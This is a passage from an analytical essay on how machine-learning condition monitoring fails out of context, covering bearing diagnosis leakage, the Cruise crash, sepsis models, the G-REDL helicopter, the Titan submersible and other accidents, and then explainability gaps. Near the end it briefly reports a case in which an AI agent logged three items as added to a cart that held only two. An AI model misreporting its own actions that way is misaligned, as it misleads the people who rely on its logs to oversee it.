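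So changing the load did no harm, which counts against the 4 mm/s example. Han and colleagues explain that speed shifts the frequencies at which a fault shows up, while load mostly affects the strength of the vibration. A network that detects the frequency pattern can largely ignore the strength. But the test was mild. The load fell by a quarter, not by half, and the training data included steady running at both loads, so only the transitions were new. The example still holds for a simple alarm on the overall vibration level, and it may also hold for a network when the load is far outside its training data.

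The claim that operating conditions are typically unavailable seems too pessimistic for ships. The bridge crew orders the shaft speed, so someone on board always knows it. The model may not receive it because there is no cable to carry it or no contract term that requires sharing it.

### How the errors enter condition monitoring

Jing and colleagues (2017) trained their network on data from an isolated gearbox. In a submarine, other machinery and the surroundings also affect a gearbox's vibration. These influences hardly vary on a test bench, so the correct diagnosis appears to depend only on the vibration.

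Because other conditions were held constant, which is normally good experimental practice, the data contains no evidence that those conditions matter. The model cannot learn from this data that oil temperature changes the meaning of a reading, and it can score highly on the same bench without having learned this.

Cipollini and colleagues (2018) studied a larger system, the propulsion of a frigate, using data from a simulator that assumed calm water and perfect measurements. Simulation was a sensible choice because wearing out real frigates to collect training data would be impractical. But a ship needs more power to keep its speed both when it heads into waves and when its propeller is worn, so a model trained only on calm-water data could easily overestimate wear in a head sea. The readings won't look unusual as long as they stay within the range of the simulated ones.

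### What the published scores leave out

Papers on fault diagnosis often report accuracies close to 100%. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers from 2025 on diagnosing bearing faults. All reported at least 94%, and five reported 100%. Eight had divided their recordings between training and testing at random, nine had done so by operating condition, and one did not explain its method.

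Both kinds of division allow data leakage, in which information from the training data gives away the answers in the test. Every bearing has small peculiarities that show in its vibration. If recordings of the same cracked bearing appear in both the training and test data, a network can learn to recognise that bearing and label it as cracked. It then does very well in the test without having learned how a crack changes the vibration.

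To measure the effect, Vieira and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings, so differences in training could not explain differences in the results. They scored the network on how reliably it ranked bearings with a given fault above bearings without that fault, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. In one experiment, they gave the network raw vibration data from bearings from Paderborn University in Germany. It scored 99% on repeat recordings of the training bearings, 87% on the same bearings under a new operating condition, and 54% on bearings that were not in the training data.

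The drop from 99% to 54% is an out-of-context error on a large scale. The network had learned which signatures went with which faults in the bearings on the bench, but this was of little use for other bearings. Maintenance crews routinely replace bearings, so a network like this could start misdiagnosing faults after the first repair.

Scores do not always drop so far on unfamiliar bearings. When Vieira and colleagues converted the Paderborn recordings into a form that brings out repeated knocks, the score on unfamiliar bearings rose to 77%. On a more varied set of bearings from the University of Ottawa, the network scored about 90% on unfamiliar bearings, which left much less room for leakage to inflate the score. Training on more bearings also raised the scores. The creators of the Paderborn dataset reported 98% accuracy with separate bearings for training and testing, but Vieira and colleagues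 tried to reproduce that result and could not.

Even 77% would be hard to tolerate on a ship. In a separate Paderborn test with the same converted recordings, a network set to catch 90% of outer-ring faults also raised a false alarm on 60% of the recordings without such a fault.

### New conditions and new machines

The obvious remedy for missing context is to supply it, as Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) did in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*. Their model receives the vibration data together with the speed, the load and a description of the bearing, including its dimensions. It processes these inputs with LLaMA, a general-purpose language model that they adapted to the task. They used ten public sets of bearing recordings, and the model had to choose between "healthy" and four kinds of fault, so guessing would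 score about 20%.

| What was new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all ten machines and their conditions mixed together | 99.4% |
| One operating condition | 54% to 100%, and above 80% in 17 of 26 tests |
| One whole machine | 20% to 63%, and below 50% for nine of ten machines |
| One whole machine, after training on a few labelled examples from it | 57% to 100% |

The model performed well under many new conditions, but less well under extreme ones. On one of the ten sets of recordings, it scored 88% at the lowest speed and 63% at the highest. Zou and colleagues suggest that high speeds excite resonances that never appear in slower recordings, so a model that performs well between familiar speeds fails beyond them. This is plausible but can't be the full explanation, because the model scored even lower (57%) at a speed that was apparently within the familiar range.

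These scores may also be too high. Each test left only one condition out of the training data. At Paderborn, each bearing ran under several conditions, so the training data included the same bearings used in the test. The tests on a whole new machine avoid this kind of leakage, and their average accuracy was only 40%.

Zou and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that, even on a new machine, the model could often tell a healthy bearing from a faulty one without naming the fault, with an average accuracy of 73%. But about 71% of the samples in their mixed test were faulty, so a model that labelled every sample "faulty" would have scored 71% on that test. The comparison is rough because the share of faulty samples differs from machine to machine, but it gives little reason to trust the model's alarms on a new machine.

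Adding five labelled examples of each fault at each of up to three operating conditions raised the average accuracy on a new machine from 40% to 80%, and in one case from 20% to 96%. But the examples came from the same set of recordings as the test, and the sampling did not prevent the same bearing from appearing in both, so some of the gain may again come from recognising individual bearings. A ship's engineer would also find it hard to provide such examples, because her own gearbox would have to develop every fault before she could record it.

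### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

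Most of what is known comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed the Quinn Emanuel report with California's Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline.

The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over to the edge of the road rather than stay where it was. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it started moving again with the pedestrian underneath.

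The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her body held the car back, causing one wheel to spin, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's movement and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have gone on for as much as 100 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is reasonable after a knock on the side, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash, but it is a terrible response when a person is under the car. The rule that chose the manoeuvre received "side impact" as its input, which did not distinguish between the two situations. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, according to Koopman, who describes the problem as one of "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the design itself was inadequate for the situation.

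The case does not fit the definition perfectly. The car wrongly diagnosed a side impact, so an ordinary mistake came before the out-of-context one. The car's map also contained an error. According to Cruise's own summary of Exponent's findings, the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane, which contributed to the pull-over. The company recalled and changed the software that November.

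A camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so the rule that ordered the pull-over did not account for the person under the car. An out-of-context error can therefore happen inside a single machine, when decisive information in one part doesn't reach the part that makes the decision.

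Nobody could have overridden the manoeuvre in a twentieth of a second. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, by which time it was already pulling over. In San Francisco, the company's press release at 12:53 the next morning did not mention the dragging because the people who wrote it did not know it had happened. An engineer told the wider company about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the accident.

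In its summary, Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The pull-over leaves little to dispute, since Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without looking.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

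Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. The first version used the same fixed weights in every hospital, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

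Researchers then tested the model in their own hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that their results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model separated high-risk from low-risk patients well in the best case, but did slightly worse than guessing in the worst.

*Transforming sepsis management*, a review of such models, attributes the variation to differences between hospitals in patients, practices and data quality. For example, an antibiotic prescription can be a strong sign of sepsis in a hospital where doctors prescribe antibiotics only once they strongly suspect it, but a much weaker sign in one where they prescribe them as a precaution. The entry in the record is the same in both hospitals and doesn't show their prescribing habits. Vieira and colleagues mention models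 that relied on antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Some of the variation may not come from context, though, because studies also differ in how they define sepsis and score predictions.

In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. This clear improvement suggests that local training supplied some of the missing context, but results still varied a good deal between institutions, and most alerts were false. The score also depends on which predictions researchers count. According to the evaluation that gave the earlier range, many researchers judge such a model once per patient, for example by its highest prediction, but a nurse who checks the screen sees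 a single prediction that may not be the highest.

### Can general-purpose models supply the context?

Out-of-context errors may seem to be a temporary weakness. Older models learned a single narrow task from a narrow set of data, whereas the latest general-purpose models have learned from a large part of what people have written and photographed, and so may already have the context that older models lacked.

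*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argued that machines "cannot sense or read context" because so much of what people find obvious has never been put into words. It also argued that a neural network cannot detect that someone is using it in the wrong setting. This is out of date as a general claim about today's models.

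Conventional software for uncrewed vessels tracks where obstacles are and how fast they are moving. It does not use the meaning of a diver-down flag, which warns that there are people in the water. Christensen and colleagues gave a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that handles images and text, a harbour scene and a set of paths that other software had already confirmed were on open water. The model had to pick one cautious path or keep the vessel where it was.

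The tests used 40 harbour scenes. The model's choices matched people's judgements better than simple geometric rules did, and it kept the vessel further away when something was on fire, without needing to be trained on burning boats. Models that answered in under ten seconds were nearly as good at interpreting the scenes as slower ones. The evidence is limited to these scenes and one run of the whole system on a real vessel.

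Broader training also helps with machinery. On the hardest of three Paderborn conditions, the model of Zou and colleagues scored 65%, compared with 39% for the best of eight earlier methods. It was trained on more machines and was also given the load and speed, so it is hard to say which made the difference. It still failed on most new machines, even though it included a general-purpose language model, LLaMA. LLaMA is not among the strongest models of 2026, and here it processed vibration data rather than reasoning about a ship, so a better model used differently might do better. Ryan and McDermid expect more data alone to "plug a few more holes" at best, and warn that it may create false confidence.

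The diver's flag, however, was in the picture. If the context has left no trace in the input, the argument about 4 mm/s applies to every model, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. Broader training would only improve a model's estimate of how often 4 mm/s has meant damage in the past.

Unlike the gearbox network, a general-purpose model has learned from engineering textbooks, so it can respond that the answer depends on the load and request that information. If a sensor or a person can supply it, the unmeasured context becomes an input and the problem disappears. This seems to me the best reply to the worry about context, and a supplier could build it into a monitoring system now. But it works only if the model requests the right information. The model can easily identify load as relevant, because any textbook on vibration mentions it, but it is less likely to check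 whether the ship touched a sandbank last night.

*Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) discusses factories where only the operators can perceive some states of the process, because those states cannot be measured. It also notes that operators often lack information about earlier stages of production. For example, the worker who runs a machine that wraps chocolate bars may not know what happened in the moulding unit. The paper cites an analysis of 136 studies in which formal rules for combining information were on average 10% more accurate than people's judgement. But the rules need the right data, and some of it exists only in what an operator has seen, heard or felt.

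The Cruise car already had the missing information in a camera image, so a model that combined data from all its sensors might have recognised the legs. Even a model that took ten seconds could have helped, because the car had stopped and could have waited. Detecting that the gearbox is at half load requires a connection to a load sensor. Only the people on board know about the sandbank, and the engineer has no reason to report it to the centre unless she realises that a decision about her gearbox depends on it.

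## Why the operator may not learn of an error

Suppose the ship touched a sandbank last night, and the knock damaged a bearing in a way the centre's software was never built to recognise. The software finds no fault, so the centre sends no order, and this morning the engineer's screen looks the same as it would if the bearing were sound.

When there is no order to question, the operator has to judge how much an empty screen should reassure her, and she may not realise she is making a judgement.

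### What a silent screen means

When a screen shows no warning, the simplest explanation is that the gearbox is healthy. The software may also have missed a fault, or it may have found one but the warning never reached the operator, because the data link was down or somebody emailed it to the wrong address.

Invented figures can illustrate how likely the bad explanations are. Suppose that a fault is present in 2% of checks, that the software detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of checks on healthy gearboxes, and that 90% of its alerts reach the ship.

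In 10,000 checks there are then 200 faults. The software detects 190 of them, and 171 of those alerts arrive. The other 29 faults leave the screen silent, ten because the software missed them and 19 because the alert got lost. The 9,800 healthy checks produce 490 false alarms, of which 441 arrive, so the screen stays silent in the other 9,359. Altogether the engineer sees 9,388 silent screens, and 29 of them hide a fault:

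P(fault | silence) = 29 / (29 + 9,359) ≈ 0.3%

The chance of a fault in this case was 2% before the check, and the absence of an alert is good evidence that there is no fault, so an engineer who sees no alert can reasonably go and do something else.

Now suppose that the ship starts running at half load, and the software catches only 30% of faults instead of 95%. Nothing else changes.

| In 10,000 checks | Usual conditions | After the change of context |
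|---|---|---|
| Faults present | 200 | 200 |
| Faults the software misses | 10 | 140 |
| Alerts about real faults that get lost | 19 | 6 |
| Faults behind a silent screen | 29 | 146 |
| All silent screens | 9,388 | 9,505 |
| Chance that a silent screen hides a fault | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Alerts that arrive, true and false | 612 | 495 |

When the screen shows no alerts, an undetected fault is now five times as likely as before, but the screen looks the same. The only visible difference is that the engineer gets about a fifth fewer alerts over the long run, which she might well take as a sign that the machinery is running better.

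The difference between a 0.3% and a 1.5% chance of a fault can change what she should do, even though both are below the 2% she started with. If opening the gearbox costs a hundredth as much as a failure at sea, it is worth opening whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%. She should therefore leave it shut at 0.3% and open it at 1.5%, but she cannot tell which figure applies.

Checking again may not help either. In the usual conditions, if misses occur at random, a second silent check cuts the chance of a fault from 0.3% to about 0.05%. But a miss caused by the half load will probably recur at every check, so a week of silence is little better evidence than a day of it. If the data link is dead, the screen stays silent whatever the state of the gearbox, so the chance of a fault remains 2% however long she watches.

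The accidents below involved these kinds of silence, as well as warnings that people received but explained away. None involved machine learning. A useful question about each is whether a person on site, with the data in front of her, would have known that something was wrong.

### A flake of steel in a helicopter gearbox

On 1 April 2009 a Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, was carrying 14 passengers from an oil platform in the North Sea to Aberdeen. Shortly before 12:55 p.m. the co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable. Two and a half seconds after that call, the crew got their first warning, which was for low oil pressure in the main gearbox. About 20 seconds later the rotor came off. All 16 people aboard died.

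Jarvis and Sleight (2011) investigated the accident for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* traces the failure to a fatigue crack in one of the gears that reduce the engines' rotation to a speed the rotor can use. Of the cases discussed here, this is the closest to the ship's gearbox, because the helicopter had a system for monitoring this kind of deterioration.

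The system measured vibration with 18 accelerometers. It also used magnetic chip detectors, which are small magnets that catch flakes of steel in the oil. A flake long enough to touch two contacts on the detector completed a circuit, and if it stayed there for 15 seconds, the system recorded a warning.

The pilots could see warnings from the detector at the bottom of the gearbox, but warnings from the detector beside the gears that failed went only to a data card. Engineers removed the card, usually once a day, and read it on the ground station, a computer at the base. The EC225, a later helicopter with the same gears, showed warnings from this detector in the cockpit.

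#### 24 March

Eight days before the crash, at 2:43 p.m., the system recorded a chip warning from beside these gears while the helicopter was cruising. By the end of the day it had recorded 667 of these warnings.

Nobody at the base saw the warnings. The card could hold about ten hours of data, and the rotors had turned for more than ten hours that day, so it may have been full. For whatever reason, the system did not close the card down correctly, so although the ground station copied all the data, its summary screens displayed no alerts and it did not print the usual report on the helicopter's health. An engineer could have found the warnings by going through the menus for each detector, but people normally did that only after an alert.

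The missing health report was a clue, as was the ground station's record, which gave the same time, 7:19 a.m., for the start and end of a full day's flying. Bond Offshore Helicopters, which flew the aircraft, had seen the problem before and called it "card lockup". But the company told the investigators that it had not known the full consequences, and the maintenance manual did not explain how to recognise the problem. In July 2010, more than a year after the crash, the same problem occurred on another of Bond's helicopters, in which engineers had found metal particles.

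#### 25 March

The next morning's first trip produced 76 more warnings. This time the card closed properly and the ground station showed an alert, but the helicopter had already left again. The engineers let it finish that trip, took it off the rest of the day's schedule and inspected the detectors when it returned. They found nothing. Then the card from the second trip showed another 94 warnings, so an engineer looked again and found a flake about 3 millimetres long.

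It did not seem unusual to him, because Bond had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and that job sometimes left particles in the gearbox. Even so, the company started planning to swap the gearbox for one from another helicopter.

According to the manual, engineers who found a particle on this detector should open that part of the gearbox and collect any others from a ring of magnets inside. The manufacturer, Eurocopter, had added the magnets to keep debris away from the lower gearbox, where it could damage other parts. The magnets caught particles before they could reach the lower chip detector, the one connected to the cockpit.

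Bond's engineers never opened it. They had also noticed an odd vibration trend in a different gear, so they thought the problem was complicated and telephoned Eurocopter's monitoring specialists. The two sides later gave different accounts of the conversation. Bond's engineer recalled telling the specialist that the particle was on the upper detector. The specialist understood that the upper detector had given the warning but that the particles were in the lower gearbox. He said he had remarked that this was strange, but Bond's engineers did not remember him saying so.

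He passed on his version by word of mouth to a colleague who knew the gearbox. Eurocopter had a written form for such enquiries, but nobody used it. Eurocopter also believed that Bond had already carried out the inspections in the manual. At 5:23 p.m. Eurocopter emailed to recommend that the engineers identify the particles and check a nut, adding that there was "no need to ground the aircraft" if they found nothing abnormal.

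Bond's engineers believed that Eurocopter knew where the flake was, so they took the email as a complete list of what to do. To identify the flake, they used a general-purpose card that described types of particle in words, without pictures. They mistook the flake, which was steel from the gear that was cracking, for silver or cadmium plating. The card called such plating "unimportant", and they cancelled the gearbox swap.

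For the next 31 flying hours, Bond's engineers inspected the detectors every time the helicopter came back to Aberdeen. They found no more particles, and the system recorded no more warnings until the last flight. The odd vibration trend that had prompted the call to Eurocopter turned out to be a fault in the ground station.

#### Would someone on site have known?

The pilots had none of the gearbox data, even though they were on board. A cockpit light for the upper detector would have alerted them to the first warning on 24 March as it happened. On 1 April the system recorded four more chip warnings, the first about three minutes before the oil pressure fell. The helicopter was at 2,000 feet over a calm sea, so a crew who knew what was coming might have had time to land on the water, though a chip warning alone would probably not have persuaded them to do it.

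Being on site with the data was not enough for the engineers in Aberdeen to know what was wrong. They had the helicopter, the data and the flake of steel, and they had the authority to ground the aircraft without asking anyone.

But consulting the distant expert seems to have made things worse. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the particle had been the only sign of trouble, the engineers would probably have followed the manual without calling Eurocopter. Instead, they followed an email from people who had misunderstood the problem. This is good evidence that separation can do harm, even though people did the analysis at both ends.

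The 667 unseen warnings were probably not decisive, because the engineers learned of the problem the next morning and were delayed by less than a day. The investigators could not explain the number of warnings. Most came 15 or 16 seconds apart, which would require a flake to touch the contacts for 15 seconds, separate for half a second and touch them again, hundreds of times. The investigators thought this unlikely and considered a fault in the recording system, but could not reach a conclusion.

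The six days without a detection after 25 March were more misleading. The engineers were repeating a test that could easily miss the fault each time, because only some of the oil from the gears flowed past the detector and the magnets caught some of the debris.

The vibration data showed no unusual trend for these gears either, but this was little evidence that the gears were undamaged. The system calculated 98 indicators for this part of the gearbox. Only 18 of them could set off an alert, and none of those 18 concerned bearings, although the crack was in a surface that served as part of a bearing. One of the two methods for analysing these bearings also used the wrong rotation speeds, so its results were invalid.

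The engineers may also have had no way to settle the matter on 25 March. Jarvis and Sleight write only that opening the gearbox might have revealed more particles. They never recovered the piece of the gear where the crack began. If the crack started inside the metal, it may have shed very little debris until it was deep.

### The submersible *Titan*

The pilots of G-REDL lacked the data, but the pilot of the *Titan* had it on a computer in front of him. The *Titan*, a small submersible, imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was the chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built and ran the submersible.

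The *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Deep-diving submersibles normally have steel or titanium hulls. OceanGate had not tested the *Titan*'s hull enough to know how many dives it would survive, and relied on monitoring to detect when it was close to failing.

One part of the monitoring measured strain, which is how much the hull deforms under pressure. OceanGate meant to analyse these readings after each dive to decide whether the hull was fit for another. The second part monitored the hull for the sounds that carbon fibres make when they break, and only this part could warn the crew during a dive.

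#### The change after dive 80

On 15 July 2022, as the *Titan* was coming up from its 80th dive, the people inside and a boat crew on the surface heard a loud bang. The acoustic sensors recorded a burst of activity at about the same time, and some strain readings jumped. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. The chief executive looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens".

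In a sound hull, strain rises in a straight line with depth, because every extra metre of water adds the same pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) shows that Titan's hull followed this pattern up to dive 80. From dive 81, the line was bent near the surface and straight further down.

The Board attributes the readings to separation between some of the cylinder's five layers. Near the surface, the loose layers deformed separately. Deeper down, the water pressed them together and they behaved like a solid wall again, so the readings looked most normal at the depths where a failure would be most dangerous.

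The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (2026) compares readings from a different gauge on the same hull during two dives to 3,840 metres, one in August 2021 and the other dive 81. Over the whole descent, the slopes of strain against depth were almost identical. In 2021, the slope between 10 and 300 metres was 21% steeper than the average for the whole dive, while on dive 81 it was 98% steeper.

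OceanGate had all these readings, but its staff plotted strain against time, with a second line for depth. Descent speed varied from dive to dive, so the dives were hard to compare. The American investigators plotted the same strain readings against depth, a standard method for testing materials, and the change was plain. They concluded that OceanGate did not know it should have retired the hull after dive 80.

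The Canadian investigators found that OceanGate staff downloaded the strain data and sometimes reviewed it, but the investigators usually could not establish what anyone had looked for or concluded. OceanGate had no rule for handling an abnormal result.

#### The acoustic warning

The acoustic system counted loud events, or "hits". According to a former director of engineering, 30 hits in a dive turned the display yellow and 50 turned it red, and at red the pilot had to abandon the dive.

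Reaching the surface from the depth of the *Titanic* and getting everyone out took about three and a half hours. The warning was useful only if the hull would last that long after the display turned red, and OceanGate never showed that it would. The company had based the limits on earlier hulls and scale models made by different methods. It never tested a hull of the final type to failure, so it had no record of the sounds such a hull makes before it fails or how long before failure they begin.

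The display made no sound when it changed colour, and the count went back to zero after every dive. Three of the eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive. An empty channel could mean either a broken sensor or a quiet hull. At least seven of the 16 strain gauges were not working properly. Most of the sensors were behind a lining that staff could not open without taking the submersible apart.

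The system also ran only during dives. The *Titan* spent part of the next winter uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland, where any water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles over open sea. The American investigators believe the hull suffered more damage after dive 82, but could not establish when. In 2023 the four dives before the last one went no deeper than ten metres, so OceanGate had no new readings from depth for 11 months.

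On the last dive, the crew sent a message from about 3,350 metres saying they had dropped two weights. This was earlier than usual and would have slowed the descent. The hull failed about five seconds after the message appeared on the support ship. The crew may have been responding to a warning, but nobody knows, because the implosion destroyed the recordings.

#### Would someone on site have known?

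After dive 80, anyone with the data and the right graph would have known that the hull had changed. They would not have needed a better sensor or more information from the people on board, who had heard the bang.

It is less clear that this person would have known the hull was about to fail. The hull made two more dives to the *Titanic*, and the strain readings did not get worse between them. The two reports also differ on what caused the change. The American report concludes that the layers probably separated when the bang occurred. The Canadian one leaves this open, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards, and that report's figure for August 2021 suggests that the line may have been slightly bent a year earlier.

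The case of the *Titan* submersible suggests that errors can stay hidden even when the operator is close to them. The chief executive of the company that operated it had full authority, the readings and days between dives to consider them, and his own life depended on interpreting them correctly. The passengers also risked their lives, but instead of the readings they had only a story about a metal cradle.

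### A burst pipeline in Michigan

OceanGate's staff missed a change in their data. Control room staff at Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, saw the alarms but attributed them to the wrong cause for about 17 hours.

Just before 6 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline split open near Marshall, Michigan. The company controlled the line from Edmonton, Canada, well over a thousand miles away. Staff there were finishing a planned shutdown, so the first alarms looked like a side effect of stopping the flow.

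Software in the control room compared the oil going into the line with the oil coming out, and raised an alarm when less came out, a possible sign of a leak. Column separation also causes a shortfall. When the pressure in a pipe drops, some of the oil can turn to vapour and leave a gap, which incoming oil has to fill before the flow at the other end recovers. The analyst in charge of the software decided that column separation had caused the alarms.

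The explanation was reasonable at first, but it also gave the staff a reason to pump more oil. They restarted the line early the next morning and ran it for about an hour, then tried again for about half an hour. Enbridge required staff to stop a line if they couldn't resolve this kind of problem within ten minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigated this accident, calculated in 2012 that 81% of the spilled oil escaped during the two restarts. The whole spill was more than 840,000 gallons.

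People in Marshall had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since about 9:25 p.m. on the first evening. Firefighters investigated but did not find the source, and nobody told Enbridge. Enbridge's staff in Edmonton had received no calls from the public and took this as a sign that there was no leak. At 11:17 the next morning, an employee of a local gas company called them to report oil in a creek.

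The pipe split less than a mile from one of Enbridge's pumping stations, and a person at Marshall with the control room's data would very probably have known. Low pressure in the pipe and a smell of oil each have several possible explanations, but together they leave little doubt. On that first evening, the control room staff in Edmonton could see the pressure readings but could not smell the oil in Michigan.

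There is also evidence against blaming distance for the missed leak. The firefighters were on site and did not find the oil, though they had no pressure readings to show them where to look. The staff in Edmonton could have recognised the leak without smelling the oil, because during the restarts the pressure at Marshall stayed far too low and much of the oil going in did not come out. The Board criticised the staff for trusting the analyst's explanation over these signs. If they had followed their own ten-minute rule, most of the oil would have stayed in the pipe, even if they had not understood what had happened.

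Doubting an alarm can be reasonable. In the gearbox example, only 171 of the 612 alerts that arrive are about real faults, so an engineer who assumes an alert is false will be right 72% of the time. The Enbridge staff went wrong by explaining one alarm after another the same way, even though each restart gave them more evidence against that explanation.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Part of the cause was the failure of an alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. A software bug stopped the program shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nothing indicated that it had stopped.

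Over the next hour and a half, three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines sagged into trees and shut off. The operators got no alarms, so they believed the network was in good order. When a neighbouring company rang to ask about a line that had briefly tripped, the operators had no alarm to match the report and did not take it seriously. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew by then that a server had failed, but they restarted it without checking with the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators realised what was wrong at around 3:40 p.m., about half an hour before the blackout spread across the region.

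Readings from the network still reached the operators' screens, but the operators would have had to search them for trouble, and they had no reason to do so while they trusted the alarms. Somebody standing under one of the lines would have seen it touch a tree, but would not have known what that meant for the rest of the network. Knowing that the alarm program had failed would have helped the operators far more than being closer to the lines.

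### From fixed rules to trained models

All four systems used sensors, fixed limits and ordinary calculation, but much of what went wrong would go wrong in the same way with a trained model. A model's diagnosis still has to travel over a link and appear on a display, and a full data card or a garbled phone call can stop even a good one. A model may also mistake a broken sensor that sends no data for a working sensor with nothing to report, unless it is designed to tell them apart.

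Anyone with the right documents could have found out that no bearing indicator on the helicopter G-REDL could set off an alert, but no document lists the faults that a trained model can't detect. The only way to find them is to test the model in each condition, and the models that failed on unfamiliar bearings show how easily a test can miss these faults. Undetectable faults are therefore probably a bigger problem with trained models than the accidents suggest.

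In another respect they may overstate it. The change in the *Titan*'s hull was obvious once someone compared the dives properly. Software that learns what is normal for a machine can make such comparisons automatically, and it might well have flagged dive 81. It could not have predicted when the hull would fail, because nobody had recorded a hull of that type failing.

In these cases, people decided to keep flying G-REDL, to dive again in the *Titan* and to restart the pipeline. None quite matches the situation that Oldfield and colleagues describe, in which a distant system makes a wrong decision and the operator carries on unaware. But the cases are evidence of how warnings get lost or misread, and they make it plausible that a wrong automated decision could go unnoticed in the same ways.

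They can't show how often that happens, because investigators study the cases where no warning came before a disaster, and hardly anyone counts the flights on which there was no warning and no fault. To replace the invented numbers with real ones, an owner would have to open a random sample of gearboxes that the software had passed as healthy and count the faults inside. That is expensive, and the gearboxes nearly always turn out to be fine.

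## Explainability gaps

If Oldfield and colleagues are right that separation does more harm when a model gives no explanation, suppliers could reduce the harm by sending operators the reasons for their orders. This would cost little, unlike opening a random sample of gearboxes.

An explainability gap is the difference between the information an operator needs to judge a decision and the information she gets from the system or its supplier. Such gaps can arise in at least four ways, and closing one may leave another open.

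### "Replace bearing in 40 days"

Suppose the centre sends this order to the ship's engineer, but the ship is running under heavy load and the bearing will fail in 15 days.

A neural network may turn a vibration recording into the number 40 when even the people who trained it can't explain what in the recording mattered. The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) points out that such a model is hard to validate when its recommendation conflicts with an expert's judgement. Engineers also can't easily see whether the model relied on a faulty sensor.

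Or an explanation may exist but stop at the supplier. Analysts often use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. It starts from the model's average prediction and gives each input a share of the difference. In an example with invented figures, the average is 90 days. High vibration takes off 35, warm oil 10 and long running hours 5:

90 − 35 − 10 − 5 = 40 days

The analysts can see this sum, but the engineer sees only the 40. Boeing similarly left the 737 MAX pilots without information that the company had.

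Sending operators the calculation behind an automated decision may not be enough for them to act on it. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of industrial systems, reports that data scientists can interpret the output of methods like SHAP but factory operators can rarely act on it. In its main example, a system that monitors workers' fatigue lists the angular velocity of a chest sensor as a leading predictor, which gives a shift supervisor little to act on. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), developers and workers rated written explanations of manufacturing models. The workers' ratings varied more than the developers', and unexplained technical terms confused some workers.

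An explanation that only the supplier can see still has some use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a job shared by several people. An operator might monitor single outputs while developers study the system's behaviour over time. The developers need the SHAP values for that. The operator's lack of an explanation does harm when only the operator can catch the error.

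The engineer may also receive a false explanation. LIME, another common method, makes small changes to the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. According to the predictive-maintenance review, different runs can give different explanations, and a simplified copy of a model may misrepresent it. The engineer might read that high vibration led to the order when the network had mostly used the oil temperature. She would then check the accelerometer, find it working, and never look at the broken thermometer.

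*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a real case in which an AI agent, ordering food through a web browser, logged three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two. The participant believed the log. *Don’t be Fooled* (2024) raises the concern that people also learn from plausible but incorrect explanations, in which case an engineer would repeat the mistake on the next gearbox.

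Finally, the explanation may be accurate but omit the fact that makes the order wrong. The SHAP sum above could describe the model perfectly without reflecting the load, because load is not one of the model's inputs. The sum and the order are therefore the same at every load, as is the result of any other check that uses only those inputs.

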